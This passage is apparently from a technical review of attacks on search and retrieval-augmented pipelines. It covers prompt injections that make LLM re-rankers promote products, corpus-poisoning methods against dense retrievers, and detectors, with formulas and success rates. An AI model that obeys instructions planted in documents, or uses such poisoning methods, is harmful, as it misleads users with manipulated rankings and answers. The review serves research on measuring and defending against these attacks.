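Larger models were mostly easier to manipulate, especially when the injection changed the criterion. A plausible reason is that a model has to understand a new definition of relevance before it can apply it, and Qwen3-1.7B often didn't. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B followed the new criterion in 75.3% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the 1.7B model.

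The Flan-T5 models resisted nearly every attack. They use an older design called encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The other models read from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading this way makes models give too much weight to instructions near the end, but they didn't test this, and the two groups of models also differ in their training. Flan-T5 couldn't produce a ranked list even without an attack, so the attacks' failure in the listwise scheme isn't a sign of robustness.

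The effect of position was often the opposite of that in Wang and colleagues' BERT re-rankers, which were most sensitive at the start of a document. In setwise ranking, the Qwen models were about 20 percentage points more likely to accept a new criterion at the end of a document than at the start. In pairwise ranking, position usually made little difference. Attacks also worked better on collections of short documents, where the injection makes up a larger share of the text.

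A document may have to win several four-document comparisons to reach the top of a long list. If it had a 90% chance of winning each of four independent comparisons, it would win all four only about 66% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore also tested a complete re-ranking. BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages, and the language model re-ranked the first 100 (K = 100) with the setwise scheme. The researchers added the injection to every candidate that human assessors had marked as irrelevant.

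They measured the damage with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. BM25's own order scored 0.51. Re-ranking with Llama-3.3-70B raised this to 0.73 without an attack, but the task-replacing attack cut it to 0.07, far worse than using no re-ranker. Flan-T5-XL stayed at 0.69. Gemma-3-1B's score didn't fall either, but it was only 0.23 without an attack.

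This is a worst case, since no ordinary attacker controls every irrelevant page on a list. The drop in nDCG@10 shows that injected documents as a group displaced the relevant ones, but not how often a single seller's one injected page would reach the top ten against 99 clean candidates. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring instructions inside documents.

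Yin and colleagues added the injections after BM25 had chosen the candidates and didn't rerun the retrieval. The injected text contains no words chosen to match the query, so it has no obvious way to make BM25 retrieve a page it would otherwise miss.

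## How attacks bring an unretrieved document into the candidate set

A dense retriever encodes each document independently of the query, so an edit can only move the document's whole vector. To enter the candidate set, the document must outscore the one at rank K, which already scores higher than nearly everything else in the corpus.

The direction in which an edit moves the document's vector matters more than the distance. Suppose vectors have two numbers, the query's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the target document's is (0.2, 0.7). The target scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If the document at rank K scores 0.70, the target has to gain 0.12. An edit that moves its vector by (0.2, 0) adds 0.16, which is enough. An edit that moves it by (−0.3, 0.4) moves it 2.5 times as far but adds nothing to the score.

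An attacker who may only swap synonyms can't freely choose which direction to move the target document's vector, because each swap offers only a few moves. The vector also usually starts among those of documents on another topic. One solution is to use the current candidates as a guide, since their vectors score well with the query and are in places that real documents can reach.

### Pulling a document towards the candidates

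The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called MCARA (multi-view contrastive adversarial retrieval attack). It works with a surrogate retriever, trained on the system's returned lists:

1. Encode the K candidates for the query and sort their vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of averages. MCARA uses 5 clusters for documents and 10 for passages. Each cluster's centre stands for one topic among the candidates.
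2. From the target document's vector, produce one version, or "view", for each cluster. A small network makes each view resemble both the target's own vector and the centre of that cluster.
3. Find the target's nearest neighbours in the corpus that are not candidates.
4. Calculate a loss that falls when each view moves towards its cluster centre and away from the neighbours.
5. Use the gradient of this loss to choose up to 50 words and replace them with synonyms, much as *PRADA* does.

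The attack looks up the neighbours again as the document moves. For one view w, with cluster centre v and neighbours u, the loss in step 4 is

−log [ exp(w·v / τ) / ( exp(w·v / τ) + Σ exp(w·u / τ) ) ]

The sum runs over the neighbours, and τ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. If there is one neighbour, and the view's similarity is 0.5 to the centre and 0.6 to the neighbour, the fraction is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If an edit swaps the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

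The attack uses separate views because five centres would otherwise pull one vector in five directions at once. The views seem to help, since the full method brought 69.9% of mixed-difficulty documents into the candidate set, compared with 62.9% without them. It is less clear why they help. Liu and colleagues write that one term in the network's training keeps the views distinct, but the formula they print rewards similar views, which may be a misprint.

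### Why keyword stuffing beat the ranking attacks

Liu and colleagues tested MCARA on 500 sampled MS MARCO queries, each with ten easy, ten middle and ten hard target documents. With K = 100, easy targets came from retriever ranks 101 to 200, middle ones from 201 to 1,000 and hard ones from beyond 1,000. A mixed set contained ten of each query's 30 targets, picked at random. They attacked coCondenser, a BERT-style dual encoder. The table gives the percentage of target documents that entered its top 100.

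| Method | Easy | Middle | Hard | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCARA | 92.3 | 66.5 | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Keyword stuffing | 88.1 | 58.0 | 35.8 | 61.1 |
| *PRADA* | 74.7 | 43.1 | 33.0 | 50.9 |
| PAT | 70.2 | 36.0 | 27.1 | 43.1 |
| Synonyms for the words with the highest TF-IDF | 40.9 | 28.0 | 14.4 | 28.6 |

Keyword stuffing, which overwrote a stretch of the document with query words, did better than both ranking attacks in every band. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' architecture. Ranking attacks exploit how a cross-encoder matches individual words in the query and document, which a dual encoder does not do.

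This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the methods also had different restrictions. Keyword stuffing could put query words in up to 50 places, while *PRADA* had to use synonyms and PAT could add only ten tokens. *PRADA* also relies on rank checks, which aren't possible for an unretrieved document.

Tests by Wu and colleagues and by Bigdeli and colleagues showed that ranking attacks can do worse than simply adding query words to a document on re-rankers too. The attacks' poor results against coCondenser are therefore weak evidence that retrieval and re-ranking need different attacks.

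*PRADA*'s loss is reasonably well suited to attacking a dual encoder, because the only way to reduce its penalties for rivals is to raise the target's own score with the query, which is also what the target needs to become a candidate. In MCARA, the query only determines which documents are candidates, and its vector doesn't appear in the loss.

Some of MCARA's advantage may instead come from its vocabulary, because it takes its synonyms from the candidate documents, which presumably contain many words related to the query. Even without the separate views, MCARA beat *PRADA* by 12 percentage points on the mixed targets. Liu and colleagues don't test the new loss and the new vocabulary separately, so either could account for this gap.

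MCARA's clearest advantage over keyword stuffing is being harder to detect. At its strictest setting, a spam filter caught 90.1% of the stuffed documents and 44.1% of MCARA's. At its most lenient, it caught 31.4% of the stuffed documents and 6.9% of MCARA's. Only 9.9% of stuffed documents passed the strictest setting, so no more than that could have both entered the candidate set and escaped detection. For MCARA, the share must be at least 25.8%, because 69.9% of its documents entered the candidate set and 55.9% passed the filter. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how many unedited documents the filter flagged, and a search engine couldn't use a setting that removed a large share of legitimate pages.

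### Adding a whole document first

Half of the hard targets remained outside the candidate set. SentAttack, which Wei and colleagues presented in July 2026, is meant to give such documents a better starting point by appending another document's text before swapping any words.

The attacker collects documents by repeated searching, encodes them with a surrogate and picks five to append. Each has many close neighbours but is far from any denser group, so the five should cover different topics. Appending each one to the target gives five drafts. The attack then swaps synonyms in each draft, keeping the three best versions at every step, to reduce

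0.4 · ‖E(d′) − E(c)‖² + 0.6 · (1 − cos(E(d′), E(q)))

Here E is the surrogate's encoding, d′ the draft, c the appended document and q the query. The first part keeps the draft's vector near the appended document's. The second favors a small angle between the draft's vector and the query's, so this loss, unlike MCARA's, directly optimizes the draft's similarity to the query.

Wei and colleagues explain the benefit of appending by treating the combined vector as a weighted average:

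E(d followed by c) ≈ (1 − α) · E(d) + α · E(c)

α is the appended text's share of the words. Suppose the target scores 0.40 with the query, the appended text scores 0.80 and they are equally long. The combined document scores about 0.60. If the cutoff is 0.70, the synonyms now have to add 0.10 instead of 0.30.

The results fit this picture. The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO documents that reached the retriever's top ten.

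| Method | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text only | 27.4 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| Synonyms only | 47.2 | 32.8 | 15.6 |
| Both (SentAttack) | 55.4 | 51.9 | 34.9 |
| MCARA | 43.5 | 28.1 | 24.4 |

For hard targets, the two steps combined had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, presumably because many documents needed both to reach the cutoff.

Wei and colleagues also derive a minimum gain in the real retriever's score:

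gain ≥ α · (appended text's score − target's score) − (averaging error) − 2δ

The scores come from the surrogate, and δ is the largest distance between the surrogate's vector and the real retriever's vector for the same text. By the paper's own earlier step, each score can be off by up to 2δ. A gain is the difference between two scores, so the last term should be 4δ. The bound also doesn't show whether the gain is large enough for the document to reach the cutoff.

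It is useful only if the appended text scores higher than the target, and their worked examples suggest that this often fails on the real retriever. One target passage started at rank 1,025. Of the three appended texts, one raised it to rank 2, but the other two lowered it to 1,339 and 6,662. The synonym step then lowered the best version from rank 2 to 18. In another example, both steps worked as intended, raising a passage from rank 8,067 to 243 and then to 1. But one of the "synonyms" replaced the name of a language with the name of an American city, which changes the passage's meaning.

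The comparison with MCARA is also less reliable than it looks. Wei and colleagues sampled 300 queries, not 500, yet all 45 of their results for the five older methods on easy, middle and hard MS MARCO documents match the 2023 figures to the decimal place. New runs on a different sample would almost never match this closely, so the figures almost certainly come from the earlier paper. If so, the 34.9% and the 24.4% for hard targets were measured on different sets of queries and documents.

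Wei and colleagues appear to have copied the wrong figure for MCARA. They report that it brought 20.1% of easy passages into the top 100, but that was PRADA's result in 2023, when MCARA's was 32.9%. The correct figure would cut SentAttack's lead over MCARA from 30.5 percentage points to 17.7.

SentAttack's own results are also somewhat inconsistent. Its top-ten rate is 36.1% on mixed documents but averages 47.4% across the three bands, even though the mixed set is a random third of the same targets. On the mixed set, it leads MCARA by only about four points. SentAttack may well be better at promoting distant documents, since it can add a whole document's text while MCARA can change only 50 words, but the size of its advantage is unclear from these figures.

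### Inserting new passages

An attacker who can add documents doesn't have to preserve an existing text. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this freedom in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* to write passages that a retriever returns for many queries, including ones the attacker has never seen.

Their attacker has full access to the retriever and a sample of n queries, and looks for a passage a with the highest average score. Because the score is an inner product, this average equals a single score:

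(1/n) · Σ E_Q(qᵢ) · E_D(a) = (average of the query vectors) · E_D(a)

The attacker needs to aim at only one point, the average query. If the queries vary widely, this point may not be close to any of them, so Zhong and colleagues sort the queries into clusters with k-means and write one passage for each cluster.

The attack chooses words with HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses gradients to select replacements. Wang and colleagues used the same estimate against re-rankers. The attack starts with a random 50-token passage and produces gibberish after 5,000 steps. Each step picks one token at random and estimates which replacement would raise the average score most.

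The top-20 success rate in the table is the percentage of unseen Natural Questions test queries for which at least one inserted passage was in the top 20. DPR is the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, and Contriever is a retriever trained on unlabelled text.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
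| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the rate was at least 50% for every retriever in the table. These rates aren't comparable with MCARA's because they are percentages of queries, not documents, and a query counts as a success if just one passage out of 50 succeeds. They also measure entry into a candidate set only if K = 20. In a pipeline with K = 100, the same passages would enter at least as often.

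The attack is harder when the passage must also carry a chosen message. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy-theory slogan and optimised only the rest, the success rate on Contriever fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten.

The attack didn't work on BM25. The passage with the highest average BM25 score for a group of queries was one common question word repeated 50 times, and it never entered the top 20. BM25 gives common words little weight, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the last. BM25 is still vulnerable to ordinary keyword stuffing, where the attacker knows the query and can repeat its rare words.

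### Why some retrievers are easier to poison

Passages that Zhong and colleagues wrote for Contriever using Natural Questions also worked on very different collections. On a set of financial questions, 50 of them reached the top 20 for 94.1% of queries. They rarely worked on other retrievers, and the success rate was below 0.5% even on the version of Contriever with further training.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) confirmed that transfer between retrievers is poor. It also found that the attack was generally weaker on newer retrievers, with at least one exception. DPR, from 2020, resisted better than DRAGON+, from 2023. The study links Contriever's weakness to the length of its vectors. An inner product can be written as

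E_Q(q) · E_D(d) = (length of query vector) × (length of document vector) × cos(angle between them)

When a retriever scores passages by dot product, an adversarial passage can outrank a relevant one because its vector is longer. Suppose the query's vector has length 1. A relevant passage whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query scores 0.9, while an adversarial passage whose vector has length 3 scores 1.2 with a cosine of only 0.4. The adversarial passage doesn't have to be close to any particular query, which would explain why a few passages can rank highly in Contriever's results on so many subjects. With cosine similarity, which ignores length, the adversarial passage would score only 0.4 and rank below the relevant one.

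In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found that retrievers using inner products were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. Models were also more vulnerable the more tightly their vectors bunched together in a few directions. They call Contriever unrepresentative because it is so easy to attack.

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* mainly criticises earlier work for relying on HotFlip, which it considers a weak attack, so a low success rate may reflect HotFlip's limits more than the retriever's robustness. The paper's own method, GASLITE, also uses gradients and targets the average query, but searches more efficiently. It keeps the attacker's message intact and adds optimised text after it. When GASLITE targeted a single known query, the passage consistently ranked first.

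Most of their tests assume an attacker who wants to reach people asking about one subject, such as a public figure, and who has a sample of likely questions. This case falls between targeting one query and targeting all queries. Inserted passages reached the top results for most such queries while making up at most 0.0001% of the corpus, or about nine passages in a collection the size of MS MARCO. Reaching unrelated queries on every subject took many more passages.

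GASLITE doesn't need to read the corpus, whereas MCARA uses the candidates and the target's neighbours. Competing documents determine the score a passage needs to enter the candidate set, but the attacker doesn't need to know that score if the passage can get close enough to the query. Information about other documents is more useful to an attacker who can change only a few words and may barely reach the cutoff.

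### Copying a document's vector

Two texts with the same vector receive the same score for every query. An attacker can therefore write text to match the vector of a document that already ranks well, without knowing which queries that document ranks for. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) use this method to fill search results with useless text.

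HotFlip changes one token at a time, although the retriever scores the passage as a whole. The 2025 method instead changes the vectors of all the tokens together and turns them back into words at the end. It has two parts:

- A reconstruction model learns to recover a text from the retriever's vectors for its tokens. On text from a collection it hadn't trained on, it recovered about 99% of tokens.
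- A small network, trained afresh for each target document, changes the token vectors to reduce (distance from the original vectors) − min(difference in words, 5).

The first term of this loss keeps the new text's vectors close to the original's, and the second rewards different words. The reward is capped at 5 so that the network gains nothing from further word changes, which would pull the vectors away from the original.

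Li and colleagues tested the method with full access to a BERT-style retriever called SimLM. For up to 100 queries from each of six datasets, they took the top-ranked document and inserted an imitation of it. On Natural Questions, the imitation took 128 seconds to write, compared with 588 seconds for a fast version of HotFlip. Its perplexity was 231, compared with 8,022 for HotFlip, so a filter for improbable text would be less likely to catch it.

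The paper describes the two methods as about equally effective, but HotFlip's passages reached the top ten more often on all six datasets. On Natural Questions, the rates were 77.3% for HotFlip and 49.0% for the new method. The new method's passages reached the top 50 more often on four of the six datasets. The new method is therefore more competitive when K is large, but a system that keeps only ten candidates would admit HotFlip's passages more often.

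The claim of equal performance rests partly on another metric, which counts an attack as successful if the inserted text outranks at least one relevant document. This is easy when a query has many relevant documents. The TREC 2019 queries have 95 on average, and text produced by adding random noise to the vectors met this standard 73.5% of the time, although it reached the top 50 for only 4.6% of queries. Li and colleagues use the same metric to argue that their passages transfer to other models better than HotFlip's, so that result doesn't show how often the passages would enter those models' candidate sets.

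### Retrievers built on language models

Many newer retrievers use large language models (LLMs) in place of BERT-style encoders. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) ran HotFlip with full access against six LLM-based retrievers and two BERT-style ones, Contriever and BGE-M3. The table gives the top-20 success rate (%) with 50 inserted passages. The questions in HotpotQA require information from more than one document.

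| Retriever | Built on | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BERT-style encoder | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | BERT-style encoder | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | Language model | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| DIVER | Language model | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | Language model | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | Language model | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
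| GTE | Language model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The study concludes that the strongest retrievers built on language models resist poisoning better than BERT-style ones, but it tested only two BERT-style retrievers, BGE-M3 and Contriever, and Contriever is the outlier. Compared with BGE-M3, the difference is smaller and sometimes reversed, since DIVER and ReasonEmbed were easier to poison on MS MARCO. Special training for queries that require reasoning doesn't explain the differences either, because ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed all had it and only ReasonIR resisted nearly every attack.

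Larger retrievers may resist these attacks better. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% against the Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% against the one with 8 billion. On Natural Questions, however, the 4-billion version resisted attack slightly better than the largest.

How widely a retriever's vectors are spread may also affect how easily it can be poisoned. On MS MARCO, retrievers whose vectors pointed in similar directions were easier to poison, as Ben-Tov and Sharif had found with older models. The correlation was 0.91, but across only seven retrievers. Li and colleagues then trained a small Qwen3 retriever to spread its vectors out. This didn't make it more robust to misspelled or reworded queries, and they don't report testing the new version against poisoning.

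Nobody has explained GTE's 0%. Unlike most language models, GTE lets each word's representation depend on the words after it as well as those before. Converting the small Qwen3 retriever to do the same brought no consistent improvement, though the conversion may have needed much more training.

Li and colleagues call their full-access test a worst-case upper bound. GASLITE's results contradict this by showing that a better search can succeed where HotFlip fails. GTE's 0% means only that HotFlip found no passage that worked, and one may still exist.

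Li and colleagues also inserted the passages written for each retriever into the corpus of every other retriever, and the success rate was always below 1%. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever therefore gains little by reusing passages written for another one. With a surrogate, MCARA succeeded almost as often against coCondenser as it did with full access, but Li and colleagues didn't train surrogates, so their results don't show how well one would work against these larger models.

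An attacker may not need a surrogate if the operator uses a commercial embedding service, because anyone with an account can send the service a text and receive its vector. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, includes such an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The attacker can't compute gradients, so the program tries random changes and compares the resulting vectors with the average vector of the target queries. This attacker can measure the effect of every edit before publishing, unlike the owner of an unretrieved page who sees only search results.

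## Whether an attack on one stage survives the other

Most of the attacks described so far target either retrieval or ranking, but in a working system the same edited text has to succeed at both.

### The argument that retrieval comes first

Liu and colleagues justify their 2023 work on dense retrievers by arguing that a re-ranker can't promote a document it never scores. An attacker whose document isn't a candidate therefore gains nothing from text the re-ranker would have scored highly.

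This is correct for a pipeline with one retriever, but it shows only that retrieval is necessary, not that it is sufficient or the harder step. In a system that merges the result lists from BM25 and a dense retriever, a document may need to rank high in only one of them. If a language model writes the final answer, it can name a product from its training data even if the retriever didn't return it.

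At first sight, the argument has no bearing on ranking attacks, because their targets are already candidates. But that assumes a candidate is still a candidate after the edit. Frozen-list evaluations take this for granted, although the retriever has to score the new text too, and the attacker chose that text to suit a different model. In the earlier four-document example, document C dropped out of the candidate set for exactly this reason. The room for error is the document's lead over the best document outside the set:

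s(q, d) − s(q, d_{K+1})

A document just inside the cutoff has almost no lead, so even a slight drop in its retriever score can remove it.

### Ranking attacks at the retriever

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of 200 queries, they took nine documents from different parts of the ranked list and edited them with the two ranking attacks, PRADA and PAT, to raise their rank in the re-ranker. They then gave the edited versions to the dense retriever, coCondenser. In the table, a positive average change means the retriever ranked the edited documents higher overall.

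| Attack and collection | Retriever rank fell | Average relative change in rank | No longer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRADA*, documents (K = 100) | 55.7% | −28.4% | 38.6% |
| PAT, documents (K = 100) | 30.2% | +7.7% | 22.1% |
| *PRADA*, passages (K = 1,000) | 49.6% | −20.9% | 10.6% |
| PAT, passages (K = 1,000) | 28.1% | +10.3% | 6.3% |

*PRADA* raised 96.7% of the target documents at the re-ranker, and 61.4% of the targets were still candidates, so between 58.1% and 61.4% both rose and stayed in the candidate set. This range is approximate if the 96.7% comes from Wu and colleagues' original experiment, which reported the same number.

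PAT's documents gained retriever rank on average, but more than a fifth of them dropped out of the retrieved set, which can happen when a document near the cutoff loses rank. PAT probably does less damage than *PRADA* because it adds a short text and leaves the rest unchanged, while *PRADA* replaces some of the words that matter most for the query. A synonym that the re-ranker scores well may still move the document's vector away from the query's.

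Whether an attacked text stays in the candidate set depends as much on the cutoff as on the attack. With *PRADA*, nearly as many passages as documents lost retriever rank, but 69% of the documents that fell left the candidate set of 100, while only 21% of the passages that fell left the candidate set of 1,000.

These loss rates may overstate the problem for an attacker who can wait for a live system to re-index the page after each synonym swap. *PRADA* keeps a synonym only if the document rises in the returned list, but in this experiment the attack was complete before the retriever scored the new text. With re-indexing, a swap that pushed the page out of the candidate set would make it disappear from the list, and the attacker would undo the swap. Fewer documents would drop out, but the attacker would have fewer usable synonyms. Liu and colleagues didn't test this version or measure how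 many documents would drop out after random synonym swaps.

### Retrieval attacks at the re-ranker

They also tested the other direction. They took the documents that their retrieval attack, MCARA, had brought into the candidate set and passed them to PROP, a BERT-style re-ranker. Wei and colleagues later did the same with SentAttack, which appends another document's text before swapping synonyms. The table gives the results for MS MARCO documents on final lists of 100.

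| Targets | MCARA, average place | MCARA, in top ten | SentAttack, average place | SentAttack, in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.2 | 5.4% | 63.5 | 13.5% |
| Middle | 82.3 | 2.6% | 74.8 | 8.6% |
| Hard | 91.6 | 0.0% | 89.7 | 4.9% |
| Mixed | 78.6 | 2.1% | 75.4 | 8.2% |

If the re-ranker had ordered the candidates at random, the targets' average rank would have been 50.5, and 10% would have reached the top ten. Only SentAttack's easy targets beat random ordering on either measure. Liu and colleagues conclude that MCARA also threatens re-rankers, but the threat appears small in their results. MCARA brought 69.9% of the mixed targets into the candidate set. If 2.1% of those reached the top ten, only about 1.5% of all mixed targets did. The same calculation gives about 6% for SentAttack.

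On passages, MCARA's successes had an average rank of 862 out of 1,000, and 1.7% reached the top 100. SentAttack's had an average rank of 742, and 7.4% reached the top 100. Users might still not see most of the passages that ranked in the top 100.

SentAttack's advantage makes sense because it appends a whole document on the query's topic, which gives the re-ranker relevant text to score. Swapping a few synonyms can move a page's vector across the retrieval cutoff without making the page answer the query.

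Neither study reports where the re-ranker would have placed the unedited documents, so it is unclear whether the edits raised or lowered their re-ranker scores. Most documents beyond retriever rank 1,000 are irrelevant, and a good re-ranker should put them near the bottom. A page that the retriever wrongly missed, like document D in the four-document example, could rank much higher after a retrieval attack.

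The two directions can't be compared directly because *PRADA*'s documents only had to stay in a set of 100 to survive, while MCARA's had to climb into the top ten. Once an MCARA page is in the returned list, its owner can also see its rank and begin a ranking attack, though each further edit risks pushing the page back out.

### Product search from the index to the recommendation

In May 2026, Yin and colleagues followed edited documents through a complete pipeline. They used product descriptions and queries from Amazon, and tested BM25 and a dense retriever separately. With K = 10 and k = 5, Qwen3-8B read five products and recommended three. It was also the re-ranker, writing out an order for the whole list.

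For each retriever, they took 200 queries and attacked the products that the re-ranker had placed tenth and sixth. The language model would not have received either product without an attack. They tested seven attacks:

- Instruction override adds a fixed text telling the model to treat the marked product as the most relevant.
- In CORE-Reason, CORE-Review and TAP, a language model writes promotional text and revises it over several rounds. The CORE texts resemble a buying guide or a customer's review, while TAP's may insist that the product be listed first.
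- RAF, SRP and STS use the gradients of Qwen3-8B to choose about 30 tokens.

The table gives the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. The frozen test kept the edited product among the ten candidates, and the re-ranker and language model then ran as usual.

| Attack | Still retrieved | In top five, frozen | In top five, full pipeline | Recommended, frozen | Recommended, full pipeline |
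|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Reason | 94.8% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| CORE-Review | 92.3% | 65.5% | 61.3% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Instruction override | 59.3% | 69.3% | 20.5% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| SRP | 76.8% | 6.0% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| STS | 71.3% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

On average, 79.9% of the edited products were still retrieved. Instruction override lost the most products at retrieval because its standard text is unrelated to the query and dilutes the description. CORE-Reason lost the fewest and did better in the full pipeline than on the frozen list. Its text repeats the user's query several times, which raises the retriever score, much as keyword stuffing does.

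The gradient-based attacks hardly worked even on the frozen list. When Yin and colleagues skipped the re-ranker and gave all ten products straight to the language model, these attacks got a tenth-placed product recommended only 1% to 2% of the time. Yin and colleagues write that the attacks collapse in the full pipeline, where they averaged 2% or less, but retrieval can't be the main reason they failed, because they had rarely succeeded without it.

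Instruction override fails only partly because products are no longer retrieved. About 35% of the products that were still retrieved reached the top five, half the rate on the frozen list. One likely cause is their position in the re-ranker's input. The frozen test put the edited product in the tenth and last slot, but in the full pipeline the slot depends on the new retriever score. Moving the same products from slot ten to slot six reduced the share that the re-ranker put in its top three from 66.2% to 31.2%. Products that are still retrieved after their retriever score drops probably had high scores to begin with, and so appear earlier in the input, where the instruction works less well.

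The language model that wrote the recommendations had the opposite bias. With no re-ranker, it recommended CORE-Review's products 40.2% of the time when they were in slot six and 30.2% when they were in slot ten.

The paper concludes that earlier tests substantially overstated these attacks. This holds for products in tenth place, where average success fell from 30.0% on the frozen list to 22.7% in the full pipeline. For products in sixth place, the average barely changed, from 32.9% to 33.1%, because instruction override again did worse in the full pipeline but the CORE attacks did better. With CORE-Reason and the dense retriever, success rose from 55.0% to 75.5%. A frozen list can therefore also understate an attack if the added text matches the query.

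The experiment used one small model, which Yin and colleagues chose partly because it was known to be vulnerable to such attacks. The cutoff was also very low. With K = 100, fewer products would probably have dropped out, but each one that stayed would have been ranked against 99 others for five places.

The researchers also tested whether software could detect the attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small model for spotting injected instructions, worked well on instruction override and fairly well on STS, but missed nearly all CORE and TAP texts. The researchers then trained it further on attacked and clean descriptions from 104 queries. When half the descriptions were attacked, its average F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, was 96.9%. When about one in ten was attacked, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of its alarms were false.

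In a real catalogue, attacks may be much rarer than one in ten. If one product in a thousand contains an attack, a detector that catches every attack but also flags 3% of clean products would raise about 30 false alarms for every correct one. The training data included all seven attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would recognise a new one.

### Documents cut into chunks

Many systems for retrieval-augmented generation don't index whole documents. They cut each document into chunks, and the retriever and re-ranker score the chunks separately. An attacker who optimises a whole document may find that no single chunk contains enough of the attack. In June 2026, Nie and colleagues measured this with

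signal retention rate = (highest retriever score of any chunk) / (retriever score of the whole document)

If the whole document scores 0.8 and its best chunk scores 0.4, the rate is 0.5. The paper abbreviates this rate as SRR, which elsewhere in this research stands for success recall rate, a different measure.

Nie and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions to test three earlier attacks. PoisonedRAG puts the target question in front of a passage that supports a false answer. RAG Paradox builds its texts by contrasting examples, and Joint-GCG optimises for the retriever and the language model together. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 English words, the attacks' median signal retention rates were between 0.30 and 0.34. With 512 characters, they were around 0.7, roughly the level the researchers say a chunk needs to get past the re-ranker reliably.

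The low retention rates for PoisonedRAG are surprising, because most questions in this dataset are much shorter than 128 characters, so the first chunk should contain the whole question and score well. The retention rate also compares a document only with itself, but chunking the corpus changes the scores of benign documents too. A chunk with a low retention rate can still be retrieved if the scores of competing chunks have fallen as much.

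The researchers then compared a retriever-only system with one that also used chunking and a re-ranker. The table shows the share of questions to which GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer. CRCP is the researchers' attack.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

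The earlier attacks lost most of their effect, but this comparison adds chunking and re-ranking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss. Joint-GCG's result still suggests that optimising for the first and last stages is a poor substitute for optimising for the re-ranker between them.

The chunking method also matters. In early chunking, the system cuts the document first and encodes each piece separately. In late chunking, it encodes the whole document and then divides the result, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, CRCP, which takes chunking into account, succeeded 80% to 86% of the time under early chunking and 70% to 77% under late chunking. With 512-character chunks, it succeeded around 90% of the time under both. Short chunks and shared context therefore weakened the attack, but not by much.

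### Why re-rankers stop some attacks and help others

Nie and colleagues found that attacks did much worse with a re-ranker, while Yin and colleagues found that adding a re-ranker to a frozen list raised average success by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on only five products instead of ten then lowered average success by 4.6 points. The re-rankers, the attacks and the starting positions of the attacked documents each explain part of the difference between the two findings.

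Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, provide the clearest evidence of suppression. In their tests, a retriever passed 100 candidates to a cross-encoder, which kept five. They fine-tuned the cross-encoder on clean data from the same collection as the test questions. The table lists some of their Natural Questions results alongside results from the product search. Success means the language model gave the attacker's answer in the first three rows, and recommended the product, with retrieval frozen, in the others.

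| Re-ranker | Attack | Success without re-ranker | Success with re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, a cross-encoder | Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| MiniLM | PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| MiniLM | Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | CORE-Review | 30.2% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | CORE-Reason | 30.5% | 49.5% |

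The two types of model differ most clearly in how they handle injected instructions. Qwen3-8B may follow an instruction in a document, as most of the language models in the earlier prompt-injection tests did. A cross-encoder only scores the instruction, which is usually irrelevant to the query.

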